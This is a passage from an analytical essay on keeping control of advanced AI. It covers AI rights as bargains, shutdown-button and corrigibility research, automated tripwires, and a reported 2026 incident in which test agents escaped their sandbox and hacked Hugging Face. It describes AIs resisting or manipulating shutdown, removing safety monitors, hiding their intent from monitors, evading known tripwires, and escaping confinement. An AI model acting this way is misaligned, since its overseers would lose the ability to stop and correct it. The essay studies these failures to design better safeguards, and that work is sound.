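### Why a right not to be switched off may fail

One way to reassure an AI is to promise not to switch it off. Salib and Goldstein consider a law that forbids people to delete an AI or change its goals needlessly, but still lets them decide how it spends its time. They suppose that if the AI obeys under this law, it gets a payoff of 1500 and its human owners get 3500. The law can work with these payoffs because the AI prefers 1500 to the 1000 it would get from a mutual attack, and the humans prefer 3500 to the 3000 they would get by leaving the AI alone.

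The AI obeys because its owners keep it under control. If they became kinder and left it alone, it would do better to attack them, for a payoff of 5000.

The right also fails if the payoffs change slightly. The 1500 and 3500 come from dividing the 5000 that humans would get by attacking an AI that held back. If that figure were 3999, it would be too small to give the humans the more than 3000 they would need to prefer this arrangement and the AI the more than 1000 it would need to obey.

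An AI would also have reason to doubt the promise. The right is a burden on humans whenever they would like to delete the AI, and the burden grows as the AI becomes more powerful. If humans expect the AI to overtake them, they have a reason to withdraw the right while they still can, which is the power-shift problem again. Threats of punishment don't help either, because an AI that already expects to be deleted has nothing left to lose.

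### Trade as a reason to keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights that companies already have, to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. They have in mind small, ordinary bargains, such as computing time in return for a vaccine design. A court can enforce these, and both sides gain from each one. They don't expect a contract to prevent war directly, because if an AI promised never to attack and then overthrew humanity, no court would be left to enforce the promise. Property rights let the AI keep what it earns, and the right to sue protects it from people who might otherwise threaten to destroy it unless it accepted their terms.

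In the paper's example, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1667 trades, each has gained 5001, slightly more than the 5000 from a successful surprise attack. An attack ends the trading, so a party that expects to trade for long enough does better by keeping the peace.

This calculation treats a gain in the distant future as worth the same as one today. If later gains are discounted, more trades can make up the difference only for very patient traders, though Salib and Goldstein say they generally would. If each trade is worth 99% as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 300, so no number of trades will reach 5000. To pass 5000, each trade must be worth more than 99.94% of the previous one. At one trade a day, the value of future trade can fall by at most about 20% a year, including any allowance for the risk that the AI is shut down. Traders could meet this condition, but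 it is much stricter than just needing more trades.

The AI must also expect the trading to continue. If it knows that its developer will retire it after 1000 more trades, it can expect a payoff of 3000 from those trades and 5000 from a successful surprise attack. Salib and Goldstein recognise that their result requires trade with no fixed end.

Rights would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which mutual attack would still be possible. Peace would be much more secure if trade were worth far more than conquest. If trade were worth 5001 to each side, a party should keep the peace only if it thought the chance that the other side would attack was about 0.1% or less. That limit would rise to 50% if trade were worth 6000, and to about 83% if it were worth 10,000.

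Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while AIs are still weak enough to control. People could then take everything these AIs produce, so by agreeing to share it they would give up something of value, which would make their intention to cooperate believable. Some evidence suggests that trade makes peace more likely among humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But none of these trading partners could copy themselves or become many times more capable within a few years.

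### When trade stops paying

The proposal depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they might, even if AIs become better at every job. For example, a lawyer who earns $1000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would give up $500 in legal fees, so she hires a slower accountant for $300. An AI short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers because it had more valuable uses for its chips than controlling repair robots.

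The argument would fail if the AI were short of energy, because people need energy to live and the AI could use it more efficiently. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would do better to take the energy for itself.

Even an AI that gains from trade might attack if it would gain more from conquest. The lawyer example shows why she would rather hire the accountant than do the work herself, but it doesn't show that she would leave the accountant's house alone if she could take it safely. If human work became less useful and each trade was worth 0.3 to the AI instead of 3, it would take almost 17,000 trades to match the value of a successful attack.

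### Rights could speed the loss of control

An AI that owns property can spend it on computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein take seriously the risk that rights could postpone a conflict from a time when humans might win to a time when the AI would win easily. But in their model, conflict is practically certain without rights, so they argue that rights are more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it.

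That reply works only if the prisoner's dilemma is the right model. If a lone attacker would get 2000, peace was already possible without AI rights, and giving the AI wealth might raise its payoff for attacking to more than 3000.

To limit the risk, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AIs could not improve their own capabilities without human oversight or invest in weapons or political influence, and regulators could require them to report how they used their computing power. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs any right to copy themselves freely, improve themselves or keep their affairs private. Fines could deter an AI that owned property, because it would have something to lose. But enforcing these duties requires overseers who can detect a violation and stop it, so the proposal depends on humans having the first move as well as helping them keep it.

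An AI's right to sue over its destruction might also weaken the overseers' first move, because it would make it harder for them to stop an AI on suspicion. Salib and Goldstein expect people to set such rights aside if an AI does something frightening, such as trying and failing to seize power. They are probably right, but a treacherous turn might give no such warning before it is too late to stop the AI.

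Salib and Goldstein both accept that their models stop working when an AI can win at little risk. Goldstein compares humans in that position to ants under someone's foot. Salib and Goldstein say that if the first AIs considered for rights are already that powerful, "we are dead either way". They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach this stage, because it must have no serious losses to fear in a war and little to gain from trade. A superintelligence might be that powerful, so their proposal is mainly about the period before superintelligence, when overseers might still win a conflict but could no longer be sure of winning.

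### Slower growth and better measurement

Some of Goldstein's other remedies, such as capping the growth of AI capabilities and restricting the use of AI to improve AI, would not require giving AIs rights. In the two-round example, these limits could mean that the overseers' chance of winning falls to 60% instead of 10%, which is enough to make a deal possible. They directly address the fear that an agreement made now will not hold later.

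He also recommends better tests of the abilities that matter in a conflict, more research into how AI systems work internally, and war games that include AIs. These would help the two sides agree on who would win, but shifting power can cause a war even if both sides know the odds perfectly. An accurate forecast that the AI was about to overtake its overseers might even lead them to strike sooner, so measuring the AI's abilities is safer if overseers can also slow their growth.

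Other suggestions are more speculative. Goldstein proposes giving AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that a conflict would have a visible border. Another idea is to publish a list that matches each human city with a computing cluster people would destroy if that city were attacked, so that both sides would know the response in advance. He also suggests building AIs with very different designs, which might make it harder for them to act together.

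A cap on growth has a practical advantage over all the bargains in this section because overseers can impose it without the AI's agreement, and without relying on its promises, while they still hold the first move. If they wait until the AI is strong enough to refuse, they will have to bargain for the cap too.

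## AIs designed to accept being stopped

A corrigible AI would never contest the first move, so its overseers would have nothing to bargain over with it and, in principle, would stay in charge however capable it became. Nobody yet knows how to build an AI and be sure it is corrigible. Since 2015, though, researchers have learned a good deal about why the obvious designs fail, and at least one later design has been tested in experiments.

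### A button and two payoffs

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets five requirements for an AI with a shutdown button. The AI should shut down when its programmers press the button, and it should neither prevent them from pressing it nor cause them to press it. Any other AI it builds should obey the button too. Otherwise it should do its job as well as it can, which rules out an AI that meets the other four requirements by doing nothing.

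The simplest design gives the AI one payoff for doing its job and another for shutting down after someone presses a button. The second payoff is hard to set. Suppose an AI expects 10 from running a factory all day, but gets *c* for shutting down if someone presses the button in the morning, which has a 50% chance of happening. If it leaves the button alone, its expected payoff is 5 + 0.5*c*. It could instead give up 1 to jam the button, which guarantees it 9, or give up 1 to get someone to press it, which guarantees it *c* − 1. So it jams the button if *c* is below 8 and gets someone to press it if *c* is above 12. Soares and colleagues proved general versions of both results.

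Any shutdown payoff between 8 and 12 is safe here, but only because interfering would reduce the AI's payoff substantially. If jamming the button or tricking someone into pressing it reduced the payoff by only 0.1, the safe range would shrink to between 9.8 and 10.2. A more capable AI would presumably lose less by interfering, so its designers would have to balance the two payoffs more exactly and keep rebalancing them. If the factory won a big order and the day's work became worth 20, an AI with a shutdown payoff of 10 would have an incentive to jam the button.

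An AI that wants to be shut down but can't reach its own off button might do something alarming to make people press it. Goldstein and Robinson (2024) argue in *Shutdown-seeking AI* that this problem is not so serious and that developers should consider building AIs whose goal is to be shut down. This goal would be a useful safeguard, because an AI that found a way to escape its overseers' control would shut itself down instead of harming anyone. But developers would have to keep the button out of the AI's reach until it had done some work, and during that time it would have a reason to alarm people into pressing it.

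Soares and colleagues reject the alternative of penalizing every kind of interference that designers can think of, because an AI that gains from misleading people still has a reason to look for ways to do so that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread. They would rather build an AI that has no incentive to interfere.

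### An AI that doesn't care about the button

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a technique called utility indifference. If someone presses the button, the AI receives compensation that raises or lowers its expected payoff to what it would have been without the press. Soares and colleagues proved that an AI with their version of this payoff shuts down on command and won't give up any of its ordinary payoff just to make a press more or less likely.

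Unfortunately, the same indifference gives the AI no reason to keep the shutdown button working. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, and software that ignores the button is slightly cheaper to write. The AI will choose the cheaper software, however dangerous the machines would be if people couldn't stop them. It expects full compensation after a shutdown, so it gives that danger no weight.

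The compensation can also give the AI a reason to press its own button. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. It could instead build a mechanical arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the AI's expected payoff with the button unpressed would be 10, and it would receive the same amount as compensation after tails. The AI therefore builds the arm, which guarantees it 10. On a larger scale, such an AI might take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down whenever they failed. Soares and colleagues thought calculating the compensation differently might solve this, but they considered the building-site problem harder.

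*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), a later study of the same approach, is somewhat more encouraging. It describes a simulated agent that makes cars and can press or disable its own stop button. As long as tampering with the button would take substantial resources, the agent prefers to spend them on making cars. Engineers can often make tampering this difficult for an AI whose hardware they control. This is much less safe to assume with a superintelligence, which might find a method that takes few resources and that they hadn't thought of.

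### Learning from interruptions

An AI can also learn to avoid being stopped without reasoning about it. If people halt a delivery robot whenever it enters a crowded corridor, the robot may learn that the corridor leads to lost deliveries and start avoiding it, or the people who press the button. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong worked out conditions under which this doesn't happen, a property called safe interruptibility. They modelled each stop as a temporary, forced change in the agent's behaviour. With some limits on how often the interruptions occur, "off-policy" learning methods can still find the behaviour that would be best for the task without interruptions. These methods estimate how well the best available actions would turn out, instead of how well the robot's actual behaviour turned out. The result helps developers avoid teaching an AI to evade interruptions, but it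 doesn't help with an AI that already understands the button and plans around it.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers an AI that does plan. The AI tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. If the person reaches for the off switch, that is evidence that the AI was about to do something the person did not want, so the AI may have a reason of its own to allow the shutdown.

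The AI has three options. It can take an action at once, bypassing the human. It can propose the action and wait for the human to either approve it or switch the AI off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Let the action be worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is then worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.

A human who always judges correctly approves the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The AI does better to wait, even though it was already 90% confident. Now let the human make the wrong decision with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth

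0.9 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.1 × 20 × *e* = 9 − 11*e*.

This is more than 7 only if *e* is below 2/11, or about 18%.

Good actions that the human wrongly stops account for 9 of the 11, and bad actions that the human wrongly approves account for the other 2. In this example, an overcautious overseer weakens the AI's reason to defer much more than a lenient one does. That is awkward, because people overseeing a dangerous system would normally want to err on the side of stopping it.

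So the AI defers only if it is uncertain enough about what people want and the human is competent enough to judge. Superintelligence threatens both conditions. As an AI learns more about what people want, it becomes more confident in its own plans and less tolerant of human error:

| AI's estimate of the chance that the action is bad | It defers only if the human's error rate is below |
|---|---|
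| 10% | 18% |
| 1% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% |

Meanwhile, the human's error rate will probably rise, because the plans become harder to judge. A human who does no better than a coin toss gives the AI no reason to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. A superintelligence might regard its overseers much as we regard the toddler. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) has a similar result for an AI that estimates human preferences with a machine learning model. If the AI has no uncertainty and the human is not fully rational, the AI will disable the switch.

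Designers could make an AI more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but it would perform worse. If the AI in the example believed that the chance of a bad outcome was 30% instead of 10%, it would value acting at only 1 and would defer to a human who was wrong up to 46% of the time. Deferring to a human who was wrong 40% of the time would actually be worth 4.6, compared with 7 for acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss is larger when the AI has more actions to choose from, as a highly capable AI normally would.

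### Fully updated deference

Waiting for the human is only one way to find out whether an action is good. If the AI could instead find out through research, at a loss of 0.5, it could disable the switch, do the research and act only if the answer was favourable. That plan is worth 8.5, so it beats deferring to anyone who errs more than about 4.5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their model, in which the switch is the AI's only source of information.

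Once an AI has learned everything it can about what people want, it has no further reason to defer to them, a general difficulty that critics call the problem of fully updated deference. If the AI can foresee reaching that point, it may also have a reason to avoid being shut down before then.

An AI that has really learned what people want doesn't need an off switch, but an AI designed to learn this may still need one, because its designers may have made a mistake in telling it what to learn. Soares and colleagues imagine programming an AI to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction without knowing what produces it. The AI would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist attempts to stop it drugging people, because its uncertainty about how to satisfy them doesn't extend to the instruction that its programmers got wrong.

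*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses small games to show how much damage such a mistake could do. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) In one game, an AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. There is also a 10% chance that its programmers got a sign wrong, so that the AI values the −50 outcome at +54. In 5% of cases, the risky action is disastrous and the AI has the faulty values, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. These cases reduce the average result by 2.5, and the other 95% can add at most 1.9, so people would do better not to run the AI at all. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because an AI that expects 54 from carrying on has no reason to follow it.

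Carey then supposed that the programmers had forced the AI to obey a shutdown instruction, whatever its values. The human can now ask for the safe action and shut the AI down if it does something else, for an average of 0.9. But if the AI can avoid the stage at which the human can shut it down, it does so and the losses return. A simple form of utility indifference solves this if avoiding that stage leaves the AI worse off, but fails if the AI gains even slightly from avoiding it, for instance by reusing the button's parts.

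Carey argues that an AI's obedience to a shutdown command should depend on something much smaller than a correct description of everything people value, such as one verified module. This seems right, since people most need an off switch when something else has gone wrong.

### When the AI knows something the human doesn't

Even a perfectly aligned AI may sometimes have a good reason to bypass its off switch. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an AI that helps someone delete files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI doesn't know that, but it knows whether the code for the job suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both of them:

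| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks permission, the user does best by agreeing on version 2.0 and refusing on version 1.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The user does better if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, averaging (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

Garber and colleagues proved that an AI can always defer to a rational human who knows everything it knows, and need never defer if it knows everything the human knows. When each knows something the other doesn't, the AI can become less likely to defer if the human gets more information, the AI gets less, or the two can exchange a limited amount.

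The user in this example is better off when the AI bypasses the switch, because the AI shares the user's goals. But real overseers can't be sure that their AI shares their goals. If they let a well-meaning AI bypass the switch whenever it knows better, they can no longer treat a bypass as a sign of misalignment. They might reasonably prefer an AI that always asks, even though the average result is worse.

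### Thornley's theorems

In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley used the theory of rational choice to prove three theorems about agents that can influence their own shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains the first, which covers an agent that can leave the button alone or make a press more or less likely.

The theorem rests on six assumptions about the agent:

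- It ranks two options the same way whatever other options are available.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better result.
- It doesn't mind if part of a gamble is replaced by something it likes equally well.
- It plans by predicting its later choices and working backwards.
- It cares about the results of tampering with the button but not about the tampering itself.

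Such an agent will try to prevent or cause a press of the button, depending on which it expects to lead to the outcome it prefers. Another of Thornley's theorems shows that the more an agent values later rewards, the more it will sacrifice to manipulate the button. The earlier model of seizing control has the same feature.

Thorstad objects to the assumption about tampering, arguing that an AI might generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when asked. His dog, similarly, would like to eat something unpleasant it finds on a walk, but drops it when he asks. A request to stop is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and the AI may also care about respecting people's wishes.

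This describes an AI with reasonably good values, but overseers need the button mainly for an AI without such values. Thorstad answers that an AI could fall well short of perfect alignment and still heed an urgent warning about a catastrophe, and that anyone who expects otherwise should argue for it. That is fair, and the theorem alone doesn't show that AIs will resist shutdown. It is more useful as a guide for designers, because it shows which assumptions a corrigible AI would have to break.

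### Preferences only between lives of the same length

The theorem allows for an agent with no preference between an early and a late shutdown. Ordinary indifference is not enough, because a small improvement to either option creates a preference, as the factory example showed. Thornley wants the lack of preference to persist despite such improvements, so he proposes training AIs to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens up to the agent's shutdown.

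An agent that satisfies POST prefers four coins to two if it would be shut down at noon in either case. But it has no preference between four coins with a shutdown at noon and ten coins with a shutdown in the evening, even if the ten is raised to 100. If it can choose when it is shut down, it picks a time at random and then does the best it can before then.

Usually an agent can't choose its shutdown time but can change the odds. Thornley proved that POST, together with some other conditions, implies what he calls Neutrality, which means roughly that the agent never pays to make one length more likely than another. Take an agent that can give up one coin to make an early shutdown less likely:

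| | Coins if shut down at noon | Coins if shut down in the evening | Chance of lasting until evening | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaves the button alone** | 4 | 10 | 50% | 7 |
| **Interferes** | 3 | 9 | 90% | 8.4 |

An agent that maximises its average number of coins interferes with the button, because doing so raises the average from 7 to 8.4. A neutral agent compares the results separately for each shutdown time. Interfering gets it three coins instead of four if it is shut down at noon, and nine instead of ten if it is shut down in the evening, so it leaves the button alone.

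### Training agents to be neutral

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first tried this with simple agents that collect coins on a grid. Each grid contains a button that delays the agent's shutdown. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with neural networks and extended it to language models.

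An agent plays the same grid 32 times and can't tell one round from another. Its reward for a coin of value *c* is

λ^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*.

Here *i* is the number of the round, *k* is the number of available lengths, and *N* is the number of earlier rounds that had the length the agent has just chosen. Dividing by *m*, the most the agent could collect in a round of that length, makes two coins out of two in a short round worth as much as four out of four in a long one. The constant λ is between 0 and 1, so the agent earns less for a length it has chosen too often. For example, if λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the long option in eight of the first ten rounds, its reward in the next round is multiplied by 0.9³, or about 0.73, if it chooses long again and by about 1.37 if it chooses short. Because the agent can't tell which round it is in, it can't deliberately alternate, so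 its best policy is to choose the length at random.

In new grids, the neural network agents scored about 0.75 for neutrality, on a scale where 1 means an even split between the two lengths. Cullen and colleagues were surprised to find that these agents also did better than conventionally trained ones at collecting the coins available for the length they chose. Their scores were 11% higher with one training algorithm and 18% higher with another.

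The two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, were small. According to the team's online account, *Towards shutdownable agents*, Qwen originally chose the longer option with 99.5% probability and Llama with 79%. After training on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts, both chose it with close to 50% probability, and almost always chose the better of two options of the same length.

A harder test used prompts that the models had not seen in training, like the noon-and-evening example. The average probability of interfering fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. Interfering was each model's most likely choice on more than half of the prompts before training and on fewer than 1% afterwards.

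Which of these figures matters more depends on how a developer runs the model. If it always makes its most likely choice, it will hardly ever interfere. But developers often let a model choose at random according to its probabilities. With a 30% chance of interfering each time, it would have less than a 3% chance of making ten such choices without interfering once. In an earlier experiment, an even smaller Llama model could choose to influence a human overseer to delay its shutdown, and training reduced its chance of doing so from 91% to 47%. So training clearly moves the models in the intended direction. But these were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and none could plan to defeat its overseers.

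### What neutrality costs and what it leaves out

Thorstad thinks POST imposes a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance in return for safety. If a short round offers two coins and a long one offers 100, a neutral agent still chooses each one half the time and collects 51 on average instead of 100. This loss can be arbitrarily large, and in real work an AI often has good reasons to keep going. Cullen and colleagues judge an agent's usefulness only against what it could achieve in the time it chose, and they acknowledge that this differs from the ordinary meaning of "usefulness".

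A neutral agent gives up less performance when it can only change the odds of being stopped. In the noon-and-evening example, it gives up 1.4 coins out of 8.4, or about 17%, and its overseers keep their 50% chance of stopping it at noon. Companies may not accept even that loss, since a rival that didn't accept it would have the better product.

For keeping the first move, a more serious problem is that neutrality rules out only interference that costs the agent something. Cullen and colleagues tested this too. The trained Qwen was close to indifferent about influencing its shutdown when doing so was free, and favoured it when it improved the result for every length. (Llama had become reluctant even then, which is safer but not what the training was for.)

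This could easily happen in ordinary work. A neutral agent might remove a safety monitor while moving a program, as one of OpenAI's agents did, if the program was easier to move without it. Being neutral about how long it runs wouldn't prevent this, because the program would be easier to move without the monitor however long the agent expected to run. The AI on the building site and the AI that reuses its button's parts have the same weakness. An AI that doesn't mind being stopped won't fight for control of the switch, but it has no particular reason to look after the switch either. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible AI to also repair broken safety measures, or at least tell its programmers about them.

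### Ranking obedience above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) describes an AI with five separate goals in strict order of importance: deferring to humans, keeping its off switch usable, telling the truth, limiting its impact on the world, and doing its task. Gains from a less important goal can never make up for losses from a more important one. For example, if the task can add at most 1 to the AI's score and ignoring a stop order subtracts 10, no success at the task can make disobedience worthwhile.

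Nayebi proved that such an AI defers even in the partially observable off-switch game. In the file example, it would always ask the user and accept an average payoff of 1 instead of 1.75. The proof also covers longer tasks and AIs that create other AIs, and it gives an upper limit on the probability of a violation if the AI has learned each goal with only a small error.

That condition is hard to meet. An AI could learn what counts as deference from a set of examples and then misjudge a situation unlike any of them. Small risks also add up over a long task. If the chance of a violation were one in 10,000 at each step, an AI would be more likely than not to commit one within about 7,000 steps. The objection to penalties also still partly applies, because a very capable AI might find actions that score well on its learned measure of deference but that no human would call deferential.

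Nayebi also shows that if attackers can modify an AI in any way they like, no general procedure can determine whether the modified AI will ever stop being corrigible. A procedure can, however, check whether the AI stays corrigible over a fixed, limited period.

### Whether the disposition would last

These designs all specify what an AI should prefer, but developers can't write preferences directly into a language model. They reward certain behaviour and hope the model acquires the disposition behind it. Cullen and colleagues define an agent's preferences by its choices. This is a sensible way to measure preferences in a small model, but it would reveal much less about a superintelligence capable of a treacherous turn.

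Thorstad is more optimistic about what training can instil. He argues that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never come across one. A model that has learned to respect shutdown requests might also respect them in new situations. Recent models comply with such requests unevenly. In tests by Biyani and colleagues, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with only 0.9% of stop orders on one set of programming tasks. In recorded sessions with real developers, it failed to comply with 18.2% of the most direct orders, which simply told it to stop now.

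Even an AI willing to stop has to know what stopping involves. Soares and colleagues ask what an AI should do if the shutdown order arrives while it is putting up a building. Cutting off its cranes mid-lift could endanger people nearby. But finishing safely might require parts of the AI to keep running for hours or days, and an AI could abuse an exception that allowed this.

The disposition also has to survive changes to the AI. An AI with Soares and colleagues' version of utility indifference would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to preserve its shutdown behaviour when rewriting its own code. POST doesn't guarantee this either. In the online discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents*, a defender of the proposal concedes that a POST agent would create other agents if that seemed worthwhile for every possible trajectory length. The defender also gives two reasons for hope. First,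 an exact copy of a neutral agent would also be neutral, and making a capable successor that wasn't neutral would probably require new training, which would leave the agent with an alignment problem of its own. Second, a neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to hide its actions and avoid an early shutdown, so people would probably notice what it was doing.

Those are good reasons not to worry much about an AI that merely copies itself, but they are less reassuring about an AI that helps train the next model, as more and more AIs do. Such an AI has no need to hide its work, and its successor could lose the disposition to accept being stopped by accident, just as it could if humans trained it. If each new generation had a 95% chance of keeping the disposition, the chance that ten generations in a row would keep it would be only about 60%. To improve on that, overseers would have to check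 every successor themselves before it took over any work, including training the model after it.

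## Tripwires and automatic stops

Overseers who cannot be sure that an AI still accepts being stopped can watch for signs that it doesn't. A tripwire triggers a stop when a specified sign of danger appears. It can shorten the overseers' reaction time even if nobody understands the AI's goals, because detection is automated and sometimes the decision to stop is too.

*Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter on control methods, describes his slightly narrower version, in which overseers keep the test secret from the AI and switch the AI off once it passes a set limit. The limit may concern the AI's behaviour (such as trying to reach a forbidden computer), its ability (such as solving problems far harder than its predecessor could), or the content of its thinking. Overseers can also add a "honey pot", a tempting chance to misbehave, planted only to expose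 an AI willing to take it.

### The parts of a tripwire

A tripwire can catch only what its designers chose to measure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. If they find something suspicious, more powerful automated investigators check the model's actions and written reasoning for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

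The threshold determines how suspicious an activity must be before the alarm sounds. A lower threshold catches more of the dangerous activity but raises more false alarms. OpenAI reserves its highest-priority alert for a likely violation of a critical security boundary.

The alert then has to reach a person or system with the authority to act. OpenAI's highest-priority alerts page its safety, security and research teams. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's monitors can either raise an alarm or pause a task without human involvement, depending on the risk.

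Overseers must also decide whether to stop one action, one run or every copy of the model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop any job in which the company runs a model for research. As 凤凰网 explains, a monitor sends Control Room the identifier of the job it wants to stop. The next time that job requests model output, the software checks whether the job has permission and rejects the request. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software rejects all such requests until the service returns. This means an AI couldn't keep running just by disabling Control Room.

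Finally, somebody has to decide what developers must show before they restart the AI. A demanding rule would require them to identify what caused the alarm and show that their remedy removes that cause. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI decided on restarts job by job, with conditions on network access, prompts, monitoring and review. Most of those conditions concern the model's surroundings rather than the reason it misbehaved.

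### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a developer runs a million AI jobs a day, of which one is dangerous. A tripwire catches 90% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. On an average day it raises

0.1% × 999,999 ≈ 1,000 false alarms and 90% × 1 = 0.9 real ones.

The tripwire wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless runs, but dangerous runs are so rare that fewer than one alarm in 1,000 is real.

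If a person must approve every stop and spends ten minutes on each alarm, the reviews take about 167 hours a day, enough work for 21 people on eight-hour shifts. The reviewers would also find it hard to stay alert, because one who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

An automatic stop avoids this problem but interrupts about 1,000 harmless runs a day. If each interruption costs $10, they cost $10,000 a day, and automatic stops are worthwhile if a dangerous run would do more than about $11,000 of damage. If each interruption costs $1 million, because customers depend on the AI or a large training run loses its progress, the damage would have to exceed $1.1 billion.

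A compromise is to pause the run automatically and let a person decide whether to resume it. Slow reviewers then delay the work without giving a dangerous AI more time. This works well for a job that can safely wait, but less well for an AI that is moving a crane.

OpenAI has a different rule for its most serious alerts. The run continues while staff investigate, but they are expected to pause it if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Suppose a developer applied this rule to all 1,000 alarms and had five reviewers on duty around the clock. At ten minutes per alarm, they could clear 720 a day, and the other 280 runs would pause because nobody had reviewed them in time. This is safer because a shortage of reviewers would lead to lost work instead of missed dangers.

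The developer might respond by raising the threshold. If this cut false alarms to 100 a day but lowered the catch rate to 60%, a dangerous run would go undetected every two and a half days on average, instead of every ten.

Adding a second detector is usually a better response, and OpenAI's system does this. Suppose a more careful detector checks the 1,000 alarms and passes on 90% of the real ones but only 1% of the false ones. Staff would then see about 11 alarms a day, about 7.5% of them real. The two detectors together would miss 19% of dangerous runs, up from 10% with the first alone.

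Honey pots can produce much more convincing alarms, because an AI doing its assigned job has no reason to take the bait. Suppose one run in a million is dangerous. If half of the dangerous runs took the bait and the honey pot fired falsely once in a million runs, a third of its alarms would be real. That could easily justify an automatic stop. OpenAI says it is adding "deception-based tripwires", which are presumably similar.

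### When the AI knows about the tripwire

Bostrom's condition that the AI must not know about the test is hard to meet. Developers publish accounts of their monitoring so that outsiders can judge it, and language models learn from published text. An AI planning a treacherous turn would have a reason to avoid setting off any tripwire it knew about until it could win.

How much this matters depends on what sets off the tripwire. An AI that avoids a tripwire for internet access has to stay off the internet, which is what the overseers wanted. But if the trigger is only a symptom of bad intentions, an AI may be able to evade the monitoring while keeping the intentions. Training can make this more likely. In 2025, OpenAI found that penalising a model for suspicious written reasoning "can cause a model to hide its intent", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI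 safety monitoring*. That is a reason to monitor the reasoning without training the model to make it look harmless.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 13* suggested that the AI halt and await instructions whenever it was 99.95% sure that it had improved its objective by at least 1%. These stops would give overseers regular chances to intervene even if the AI showed no sign of danger. But the commenter conceded that the AI would expect further requests and could prepare for them. Overseers would also have to recognise at each halt whether something was going wrong.

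### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model with a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It had turned off some safeguards so that the results would show what the models could really do. AI agents running on these models got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives this timeline, with times in UTC:

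| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left messages for one another on a shared internal service, then reached the internet | An internal team saw signs of both |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the service | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff discovered the takeover, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
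| 8 July | Reached the internet again | No recorded response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not know |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer |
| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert came at 12:03, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, blocked ExploitGym and told the public |

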